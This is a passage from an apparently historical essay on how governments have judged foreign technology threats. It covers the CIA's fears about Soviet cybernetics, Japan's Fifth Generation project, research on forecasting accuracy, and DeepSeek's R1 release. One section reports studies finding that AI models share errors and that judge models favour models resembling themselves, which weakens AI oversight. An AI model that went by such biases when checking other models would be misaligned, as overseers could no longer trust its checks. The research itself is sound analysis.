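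The CIA soon came to share the alarm. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people in the Defense Department, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies.

### The network that did not exist

The CIA's claims about the Soviet network became more detailed each year. Gerovitch compares them with what Soviet scientists actually had.

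| What the CIA reported | What existed |
|---|---|
| 1964: planners had chosen a Moscow site for the center of a national economic information system, and architects were drawing up the plans | The institute developing the system had a few rooms and no computer. Builders finished its own building in the mid-1970s |
| 1965: computer centers would be linked region by region by 1967 | In 1967 the institute received its first computer and installed it in a local high school. Its first "network" joined two machines |
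| 1966: 350 computer centers might become parts of the network | A typical center had one computer and no connection to any other. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968 |

Some of the CIA's individual facts may have been correct, since plans can exist years before anyone finishes building what they describe. In *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), the CIA's analysts wrote that the network was "still at an early stage". They counted 350 computer centers, up from 240 a year earlier, but a footnote described the extra 110 as "built or identified" during the year, so part of the growth could have come from the CIA finding older centers. An official who read quickly was more likely to remember the analysts' description of the network as the future "nervous system" of the Soviet government than these qualifications.

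Soviet scientists and officials tried repeatedly to build such a network between 1959 and 1989, but every attempt failed, as Peters's *How not to network a nation* (2016) recounts.

### Reading a lobbying campaign as policy

According to Gerovitch, CIA analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. The Soviet state controlled its press, so an American analyst could reasonably assume that what appeared there had official backing, and the Party had endorsed cybernetics in general terms. But the scientists were using the press to persuade their own government, which was unconvinced. Planning the economy by computer would have taken power from the officials who planned it, and they delayed the reform with reviews and reorganizations until it failed. When the institute's economists asked the Defense Ministry to share the network it was building, the ministry refused,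 saying that it got all the money it asked for and that neither side would get any if they cooperated.

The Soviet government brought computers into economic management in the 1970s. Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that each ministry then built its own system, incompatible with the others.

Soviet publications also contained plenty of evidence against the alarm, for readers who looked at how the machines worked as well as what their champions promised. Holland (1967), who followed the Soviet press for the RAND Corporation, reported in *Soviet Cybernetics* that even the best Soviet computers had input and output devices that broke down nearly every day and magnetic tapes that could not hold information for longer than a month. Holland (1971) noted in *Soviet Cybernetics Review* that one industrial ministry had found only 27% of the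 engineers and 40% of the applied mathematicians it wanted.

Others seemed to confirm the CIA's view. A reviewer of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* suggested in an American journal in 1963 that cybernetics might be one of the weapons with which Nikita Khrushchev meant to "bury" the West. The same year George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, sent Wiesner a manuscript predicting that a "computer-gap" would replace the missile gap as the public's worry. The CIA, the reviewer and Paloczi-Horvath all seem to have relied heavily on what the Soviet enthusiasts said about themselves, though an official could have counted them as three independent sources.

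### The CIA's 1964 report on Soviet AI

The CIA did better when it asked how good Soviet AI research was. In September 1964 it issued *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which covered work on search, pattern recognition, machine learning, planning and models of the brain. The analysts relied chiefly on published Soviet literature and concluded that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research and would probably progress at least as fast.

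They wrote that Soviet progress on search, pattern recognition and learning compared favorably with American progress, and that neither country had got far on planning and induction. They judged the Soviet Union to be two to three years behind, as of 1961, on "self-organizing" systems, which improve their own programs. They based that figure on papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev, which they found similar in topics and level to those from a 1959 American conference. This is an early example of expressing a capability gap in years.

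The analysts described small but real experiments. Mark Ayzerman, at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, had taught a computer to recognize handwritten digits. His program treated each training example as a point surrounded by a "potential" that decreased with distance. To identify a new digit, it added up the potentials from the examples of each digit and chose the digit with the highest total. Trained on ten examples each of five digits, it identified every test image correctly; with all ten digits, it got 85% right. The analysts noted that an American device for identifying sonar contacts, then entering service, used a very similar method.

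Later developments support the analysts' view of the quality of this work. In their 1966 report they called the method of potential functions probably the main Soviet mathematical contribution to the problem. In 1992 Vladimir Vapnik, who had worked at the same Moscow institute, and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories used the idea in support vector machines, which became one of the most widely used methods in machine learning. The CIA had also forecast that significant theoretical results were highly probable within five years. In 1968 Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the first of the founding results of statistical learning theory.

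The analysts wrongly expected that Soviet engineers could produce the equipment once the theories were ready, and that Soviet progress would match or exceed the West's. The Soviet Union lacked the computers for either. Scientific papers are good evidence of what a country's best researchers understand, but not of how many machines its factories can deliver. The papers also presented the developers' own results. The CIA repeated one such result, that a Ukrainian system had misread only 2 of 35,000 typed numbers, but qualified it with "reportedly".

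The choice of expert could also have changed the assessment. The CIA remarked that American AI researchers belonged to rival schools with no common standard. An expert who found none of his own school's kind of work in the Soviet Union would rate the country poorly, while an expert from a rival school would credit the Soviets with avoiding a dead end. The analysts avoided this by comparing work on the same problems, whatever the method. But the comparison may have depended heavily on one person. The forms the CIA released with the report list a single analyst, from its Life Sciences Division, whose name is redacted.

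The report also cites an Atomic Energy Commission document of March 1964, "The Meaning of Cybernetics in the USSR", to support its statement that the Soviet government was putting more and more emphasis on cybernetics. The CIA had issued a memorandum with exactly that title in February, the same month it sent its secret report to the Commission and other agencies. The Commission's document was almost certainly the CIA memorandum with a new number. A reader who checked the footnote would have thought that a second agency held the same view.

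### The panel that turned down the money

Wiesner's panel first met in 1963. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith of MIT led it, and the members included the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. Willis Ware of RAND, another member, had inspected Soviet computers in 1959 with an American delegation.

The White House already had a competent rebuttal within three weeks of Ford's briefing. On November 1, 1962, nearly four weeks before the president asked for a panel, Arrow wrote to Walter Heller, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. He thought that all the Soviet work on mathematical planning amounted to no more than the combined work of American corporations in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations efficiently. The Soviets were collecting a huge amount of economic data, but nobody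 had worked out how to make good use of it. In Arrow's view, the United States could improve its economic policy simply by getting better information, and computers might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, took part in the panel's work. He wrote in his 1991 autobiography that American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years if the panel had reported that the Soviet project was dangerous. The panel instead reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story".

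How much an official should learn from an expert's answer depends on whether the expert stands to gain from it. Suppose an official thinks a threat is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and she consults an expert with nothing to gain, who would confirm 90% of real threats and 10% of imaginary ones. His confirmation would raise the probability that the threat is real to 90%, and his dismissal would lower it to 10%. Now suppose the expert's laboratory will receive money if she is alarmed, and he would confirm 98% of real threats and 50% of imaginary ones. His confirmation would raise the probability only to 66%, but his dismissal would lower it to 4%. On these assumptions, the panel's dismissal should have counted for more because its members' fields would have profited from the alarm.

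There are reasons to discount Simon's story a little. He was writing nearly thirty years later, about his own side's honesty. Wiesner, who chose the members, considered the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme" and may have picked people who agreed. But the evidence has favored their view. When Wiesner toured the Soviet Union in 1964, he could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

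American AI researchers got generous funding anyway, starting in 1963, from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It funded a large project at MIT, where Marvin Minsky worked, and he remembered the period as "heaven". J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office that provided the money, was close to Wiesner and had worked with two of the panel's members. Gerovitch thinks the scare also drew science administrators' attention to computing. The people who advised on the Soviet threat, studied AI and funded it belonged to one small circle, many of them from MIT, so an official would have had trouble finding an expert with no stake in the subject.

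Those raising the alarm also had interests at stake. The CIA had a unit devoted to the Soviet cybernetics threat, and it kept publishing after the panel disbanded following Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. In November 1964 Ford presented his case publicly at a Georgetown University conference. An Air Force commander took up the theme in a 1967 military journal article, warning that Moscow might one day impose a computerized system on Americans. RAND's *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964) gave a calmer introduction to officials and officers who had noticed the Soviets' strong interest in the subject. But no technical body with the panel's standing remained to answer each new CIA report.

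### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year computer plan to an international conference in Tokyo. Its planners called the machines a fifth generation, following those built from vacuum tubes, transistors and two generations of chips. The new computers would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. They would understand speech and pictures and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, with about 40 researchers on loan from companies and government laboratories.

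The Japanese government, unlike the Soviet one, had adopted the plan and was paying for it. Foreigners also had a good reason to believe that MITI could deliver. Japanese companies had just taken most of the world market for 64-kilobit memory chips, after a research project in which MITI had persuaded rival manufacturers to cooperate. But that success was weak evidence about AI. The chip makers had caught up with, and then improved on, a product that Americans already knew how to make, whereas nobody knew how to make a computer that understood ordinary speech.

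Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a pioneer of *expert systems*, programs that solve problems by applying rules collected from human specialists, did more than any other scientist to explain the plan to Americans. He had earlier written *Soviet cybernetics and computer sciences, 1960* (Feigenbaum, 1961), a report to RAND and the Air Force on what he saw when he visited the Soviet Union for a scientific congress. He was an invited speaker at the Tokyo conference, and in 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming the new wealth of nations, that Japan might come to dominate the computer industry, and that the United States should set up a national center for knowledge technology.

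Feigenbaum had helped found two companies, IntelliGenetics and Teknowledge, that sold AI software and services. Like Simon, he stood to gain from the alarm he was raising. That doesn't show he was insincere, since he had believed in expert systems long before he had a company to sell them. But by the earlier calculation, his endorsement should have changed an official's view much less than the same words from someone with no stake.

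For the Japanese plan, MITI's planners had taken expert systems largely from American work and *logic programming*, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers, from researchers in France and Britain. Western specialists could cite Japan's choice as proof that their approach was important, and ask for money to pursue it. The choice was weak proof, because the same specialists' papers had persuaded the planners.

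### What the book did and did not cause

Governments had begun to respond before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and the government then appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. In September 1982 the committee recommended a national research program, and the Alvey Programme began in 1983. It cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. The committee saw the Japanese plan as a competitive threat, and it also feared competition from the American response to Japan.

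British AI researchers had their own reason to welcome the Alvey Programme. Their funding had been short since 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh report on the field for the government's science funding body. The programme paid for AI again, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

In the United States, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, was already planning a large push in computing in 1982. DARPA published the plan for its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983 and expected to spend $600 million in the first five years. It promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The plan's subtitle began "New-Generation Computing Technology", nearly matching the name of Japan's Institute for New Generation Computer Technology. In their 2002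 history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman trace its design mainly to Kahn's own ambitions and say the Japanese threat was most useful for persuading Congress.

The book therefore had a smaller role than its fame suggests. It cannot have caused the Alvey report, which came out first, and it probably did not shape the technical side of DARPA's plan. But it gave politicians and journalists a clear story about Japan while Congress was deciding whether to fund the plan. Even without the book, the loss of the memory-chip market and the rapid growth of the defense budget under President Reagan would have favored such a program. Ford's influence in 1962 is easier to establish, because Schlesinger's memo followed his by three days and had no other obvious source.

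Some people doubted the threat from the start. In October 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a critic of AI, attacked the book at length in the *New York Review of Books*, questioning what the promised machines could do and whom they would serve. In 1984 a panel of American computer scientists, working for the Commerce Department, reported that Japan was behind the United States in basic computer research. Japan's own computer companies lent researchers to ICOT but left the government to pay nearly all the costs, which suggests that they did not expect products from it soon.

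### How the Fifth Generation ended

MITI ended the main project in 1992, after spending about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. ICOT had built parallel computers with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs very fast, but it had not produced machines that could converse, interpret pictures or translate as the planners had promised in 1981. Ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted special hardware for logic programming. MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

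DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years. The program advanced speech recognition and parallel computing, but its self-driving vehicle and pilot's assistant fell well short of what the armed forces had been promised. The British government replaced the Alvey Programme with a much smaller one. Some of the research in these programs was arguably worth paying for whatever Japan did, but that does not make the estimate of Japan any more accurate, and it would have misled an official who needed to know how strong Japan was.

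In 1993 American government agencies published a study of expert systems in Japan. Its panel credited ICOT with real progress in parallel computing but found that the project had little effect on the expert systems Japanese companies used. Feigenbaum chaired the panel, thirty-two years after he had reported on Soviet computing for the Air Force.

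## Experiments and scored forecasts

The missile gap, the Iraq estimate and the cybernetics scare are famous because they were false alarms. Commissions and historians seldom investigate an estimate that turned out to be right. The famous cases alone therefore can't show how often analysts are wrong, or whether small groups are wrong more often than large ones. Answering those questions also requires cases in which small groups were right and large ones were wrong.

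Most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin observed in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). One exception is a Canadian government unit whose analysts leaned toward the correct outcome in 94% of the forecasts that researchers could score, leaving about 90 misses. A historian who saw only those misses could describe them accurately and still give a misleading picture of a unit that was usually right.

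### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an analyst says there is a 90% chance that a ceasefire will collapse by June. If it does, she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it holds, she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

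One score means little, because even an excellent analyst will sometimes give 90% to something that doesn't happen. If she makes ten such forecasts and nine come true, her average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. If she had said 60% each time, she would have averaged 0.18, and if she had said 100%, 0.10. She does best by giving the probability she believes, provided her beliefs are sound.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

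Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined nearly seven years of internal reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest were explanations of past events or predictions that depended on some other event. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to 1,943 of the forecasts. Two outside experts determined what had happened. They could not judge about a fifth of the cases, usually because the forecast was too vague, and 1,514 remained after a few other exclusions.

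The Canadian forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which such events happened would have scored 0.240. The Canadian forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, while the best political experts in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock accounted for about 20%.

Experience helped too, unlike in Tetlock's research. The senior analysts were better than the junior ones at separating events that would happen from those that would not, and seven senior analysts wrote 68% of the forecasts. This is some of the best evidence for trusting a few good specialists. But a manager reviewed each forecast, and the analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting.

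The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened even more often than their numbers implied, especially on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the numbers more extreme, for example changing 75% to 90%, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They derived and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. Canadian officials could not have made the correction themselves, because the finished reports left out the numbers.

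The analysts' scores depend partly on how hard the questions were. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in *Judging political judgment* that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that the analysts scored almost perfectly on more than half of them. Experts sorted the questions into easier and harder only after they knew the answers, and knowing an outcome can make a question look easier than it was. If nobody dies in a clash between Chinese and Japanese ships this year, an analyst who put the risk at 30% gets a worse score than one who put it at 1%, though a single nervous officer might have changed the outcome.

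The Canadian researchers gave a partial answer in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 they could, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were about as accurate on the key judgments, which the reports singled out as most important, as on the rest. That counts against the idea that trivial questions had inflated the score, although important questions can also be easy.

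### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

By 2010 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had set up classified prediction markets, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. In such a market, employees with security clearances buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

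In 2018 researchers compared one of these markets with the agencies' written analysis. They took 99 questions from 41 reports that several agencies had agreed on, and posted them on the market. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each report implied. On average the market gave about 70% to what happened, and the reports, as the analysts interpreted them, gave 58%.

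A psychologist who reanalyzed the data doubted that the market deserved the credit. The five readers had also written down their own forecasts before opening the reports, and these were about as accurate as the market's. Their estimates of what a report meant had a correlation of 0.52 with what they already believed. The results may therefore reflect the readers' prior beliefs as much as the content of the reports. The traders had also chosen which questions to answer, which analysts can seldom do.

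The experiment is more persuasive about how officials read. At least two people estimated the implied probability on 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Two officials could therefore read the same coordinated report and disagree about whether an event was likely.

The reports also seemed to warn too often. Of 24 events that readers thought a report gave a 60% to 80% chance, eight happened. Of 22 that they thought a report gave a 40% to 60% chance, two did. Tetlock and Mellers had noted that missing a major event usually hurts forecasters more than predicting one that never comes, so American analysts may have had good reason to lean toward warning. However, these probabilities are the readers' interpretations, and the analysts who wrote the reports might have chosen lower ones.

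### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA also paid for public forecasting tournaments, in which five university teams answered hundreds of questions like those that intelligence analysts face. One asked whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before May 10, 2014. Teams could use any method, and the one with the best Brier score would win. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead, won. Its members explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that they had no statistical models for most questions and relied on volunteers from around the world.

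*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) covers two years of the contest, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Some people were consistently better than others. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted who would do well, as did training in probability and working in a team that shared information and discussed its reasons.

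The project put its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that these teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the project's best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar time spans. They also cite a newspaper column's claim that the project's methods had outdone the intelligence community, but the government has not published the scores behind that claim.

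The tournament's most useful feature for an official trying to find the one expert worth following was its number of questions. Ten answers are too few to tell a gifted analyst from a lucky one. But after 100 independent questions, an analyst who is right 60% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of getting at least 80 right, while one who is right 90% of the time will almost certainly do so. The best volunteers were mostly generalists who read up on each subject, so a government may not need a rare specialist for short-range questions with plenty of public information.

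### Seeing other people's estimates

The teams' success is surprising at first, because people who talk to one another come to share mistakes. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) showed how little contact this takes. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for coming close to the truth. Depending on the question, they saw none of the others' answers between rounds, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates.

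When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The range of estimates tended to shift so that the true answer lay near its edge, and sometimes outside it. An official who judged the uncertainty by the spread of opinions would have greatly underestimated it.

The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a capability gap is really 10 months and two analysts estimate it at 6 and 16. Their average is 11, which has a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the variance is 25. After comparing notes, the analysts revise their estimates to 10.5 and 11.5. The average individual squared error falls to 1.25 and the variance to 0.25,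 but the group's average is still 11, so its squared error is still 1.

Both analysts' estimates are now closer to the truth, which helps an official who consults only one of them. But an official who consults both gains nothing, and the range she now hears for the gap, 10.5 to 11.5 months, does not include the correct figure.

Whether contact between members improves a group's average estimate depends partly on who influences whom. In 2017 Damon Centola and two colleagues published an online experiment in which people made estimates, saw what others in their network had answered, and revised. The average became more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was connected to everybody, the average was more likely to get worse, because it moved toward that person's estimate whether or not the person was right.

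The group average improved in the equal networks because people whose first estimates were good changed them less than people whose estimates were bad. Suppose the truth is 10, and two people start at 8 and 20, for an average of 14. If the better estimator moves a quarter of the way toward the average and the worse one moves three quarters, they end at 9.5 and 15.5, and the average falls to 12.5. When one dominant person is at the center of the network, the others mostly move toward that person's estimate. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals again improved but the group average did not change noticeably, so the collective gain is less dependable than the individual one.

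Centola (2022) reviewed this research in *The network science of collective intelligence* and concluded that groups estimate best when no member is much more central than the others, while noting that the findings vary. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes part of the disagreement between experiments to how people's first guesses are spread. The experiments support the result from the models of shared error that consulting one central specialist does more harm than everybody consulting one another. They do not support keeping experts apart altogether. The Good Judgment teams exchanged reasons, while Lorenz's students saw only numbers and could not tell who was well informed.

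Some intelligence problems are also more like searching for a solution than estimating a number. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, somebody had to think of the right rocket, and then anyone could check its measurements. Centola reports that groups solve complex problems of this kind better when ideas travel slowly between members. In a densely connected group, everybody soon copies the first decent answer and stops looking for a better one. An agency that circulates its leading theory to every analyst on the first day may likewise cause them to stop looking too early.

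### A technique meant to protect analysts from themselves

Agencies have also tried to improve how individual analysts reason. A well-known method is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised to stop people from favoring the explanation they thought of first. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, marks whether each item fits or conflicts, and picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks recommend it.

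*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of training in the method and were told to use it. All 50 then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. Under Bayes' rule, one tribe was clearly the most likely, with a probability of 46%.

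Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique chose that tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion (33%). Guessing would have given 25%. The technique did make analysts pay more attention to which facts distinguished between the tribes. But only three of the 25 who used it took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use it. The method has no step for that information. Analysts who used it also scored the evidence less consistently, and some reached conclusions that did not match their own tables.

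The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm, and most of the analysts were fairly new to the job. The puzzle was also tidier than real work, in which sources lie and facts are missing. The researchers saw no reason to expect the method to do better under harder conditions.

The method also has a weakness when experts share sources. Its table gives each item of evidence its own row, so an analyst could have filled nearly a hundred rows with reports from one source, Curveball, and seen an impressive pattern.

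In a separate analysis of the same experiment, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged the results across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging worked well here because the analysts had made their judgments separately.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies recommended an untested method for so long because respected insiders supported it. Those insiders had shrewd ideas about how analysts go wrong, and their colleagues adopted the remedies without testing them. The habits of a whole profession came to depend on the intuitions of a few people, as a government's beliefs about a foreign program can.

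### Consulting the same few AI models

An analyst can now ask an AI model whether a Chinese company's technical claim is plausible, and ask a second model to check the first. The second model's check is less useful if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

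Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favored other models whose mistakes resembled their own.

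Correlated errors can substantially weaken the evidence an analyst gets from agreement between models. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they made errors independently and chose wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be right about 94% of the time. If instead they were both wrong on 20% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an answer they agreed on would be right about 83% of the time. Agreement would still help, but the chance that an agreed answer is wrong would nearly triple, from 6% to 17%.

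These were test questions with known answers, and models may share more or fewer errors on questions about secret foreign programs. Shared errors seem especially likely there, because the models have learned from many of the same public documents. If the press has repeated one engineer's claim, several models may have learned it. Five agencies that each consult a model from a different company could then all get that engineer's claim, even if no one copied anyone else.

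### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have a worse record on AI than on politics. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on several tests in mid-2022. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13%, but it was about 50%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and subject specialists. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but their Brier score was still about 0.84, compared with about 0.95 for the superforecasters,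 where 1 is the worst possible. Combining the two groups' forecasts would have helped very little, because both were too low.

Technology experts sometimes expect too much. The magazine *MIT Technology Review* publishes lists of technologies that it expects to be breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 of these predictions after 10 to 15 years and found that only four had led to more than $10 billion in sales. This is a demanding test because an invention can matter without selling that much. Still, officials could not correct expert forecasts simply by assuming that progress will be faster than the experts predict.

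None of these forecasts concerned the gap between Chinese and American AI. A forecaster who underestimates both countries equally will still get the gap right, and one who predicts American progress perfectly might misjudge it because she doesn't understand how Chinese companies work. Scores on general AI questions are therefore weak evidence of who should advise a government on China.

### From public questions to secret programs

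The scored forecasts cover the kinds of events that make the news, such as whether a president will win, a truce will hold or a missile will be launched before May. The answers arrive within months and are usually public. By contrast, the errors on the missile gap and Iraq were mostly about the present, such as how many launchers were ready or what a shipment of tubes was for. Mandel and Barnes did not score judgments that explained past or current events, which made up a quarter of those in the Canadian reports, so the 94% figure does not measure how well the same analysts made such judgments.

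Foreign governments and companies also hide their programs, sometimes by planting false evidence, whereas tournament forecasters seldom face opponents trying to fool them. The forecasters also learn their scores soon, while analysts of secret programs can't learn from mistakes that nobody reveals to them.

The experiments on how people influence one another probably apply better to specialists, because they concern how opinions combine rather than how hard the subject is. But Lorenz and colleagues found that this influence did less harm when people were more confident in their answers, and specialists may change their answers less readily than students estimating Swiss crime figures.

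Governments could still build a partial record of their analysts' accuracy by asking related questions whose answers can be checked. Each quarter, an agency could ask its analysts whether a named Chinese company will publish a new model by a certain date, how the model will score on CAISI's tests, and whether satellite images will show a given data center in operation. Doing well on a hundred such questions would not prove that an analyst can judge what the company keeps hidden, but doing badly would be a good reason not to treat her opinion on the hidden model as decisive.

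## DeepSeek in January 2025: who knew and who was surprised

On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, meaning an AI model that writes out its working before it answers. According to *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025), R1 matched or nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first shown o1 to the public four months earlier. By January 27, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free download in Apple's American store. That day Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost about $600 billion of its market value.

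American officials seem to have underestimated a rival this time, whereas they overestimated one in most of the earlier cases. Anyone could test R1 immediately because DeepSeek published its weights. It is much harder to establish who had expected the model, what it had cost and how many chips the company owned.

### What anyone could read beforehand

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that Chinese media published admiring profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, which described its hope of building AI as capable as a person and even the size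 of its new office. An analyst who found these profiles would have learned that DeepSeek was ambitious, which was true of many Chinese startups.

Better evidence appeared in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites four earlier papers on DeepSeek's models, all from that year. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May. The method compresses what a model has to keep in memory during a conversation. Patel and colleagues estimate that it saves about 93% of that memory and report that it attracted the attention of leading American companies. A specialist who read the V2 paper could see that DeepSeek was inventing techniques as well as copying them.

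Some of the evidence was in English and easy to follow. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes an interview, published in English in 2024, in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm where Patel and his colleagues work, had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers, pointed out in late January that DeepSeek had published test results for a preview of R1 in November. In December, DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a training cost figure that alarmed investors a month later.

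### What officials and companies expected

At a conference in June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, described a briefing her team gave before the company released o1. They told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department, that OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek arrived five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). The estimate was right about the timing, but Mulligan said the surprise was that the first lab to catch up was Chinese.

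Even that is open to dispute, because Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 that Patel and colleagues thought was about as good. But the briefing shows how an accurate figure can mislead. OpenAI had estimated its lead over all competitors, so an official who assumed that the nearest one was American would have thought China was much further behind.

Officials had also misjudged which chips Chinese companies could get. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to the House science committee, describes the mistake based on conversations with government sources. When the Commerce Department restricted chip exports in October 2022, officials expected Chinese customers to be left with a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new compliant one. Nvidia instead disabled part of its existing chips, a shortcut that a chip engineer could have told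 officials about in 2022. This slowed the connections between chips but not their processing, and Nvidia sold the results as the A800 and H800. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the new chips until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products in China during roughly that year.

About a week after R1's weights became public, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (Bloomberg Government, *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, 2025). Meyer judged in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (*Fortune*, 2025) that the new administration had been caught out as badly as investors.

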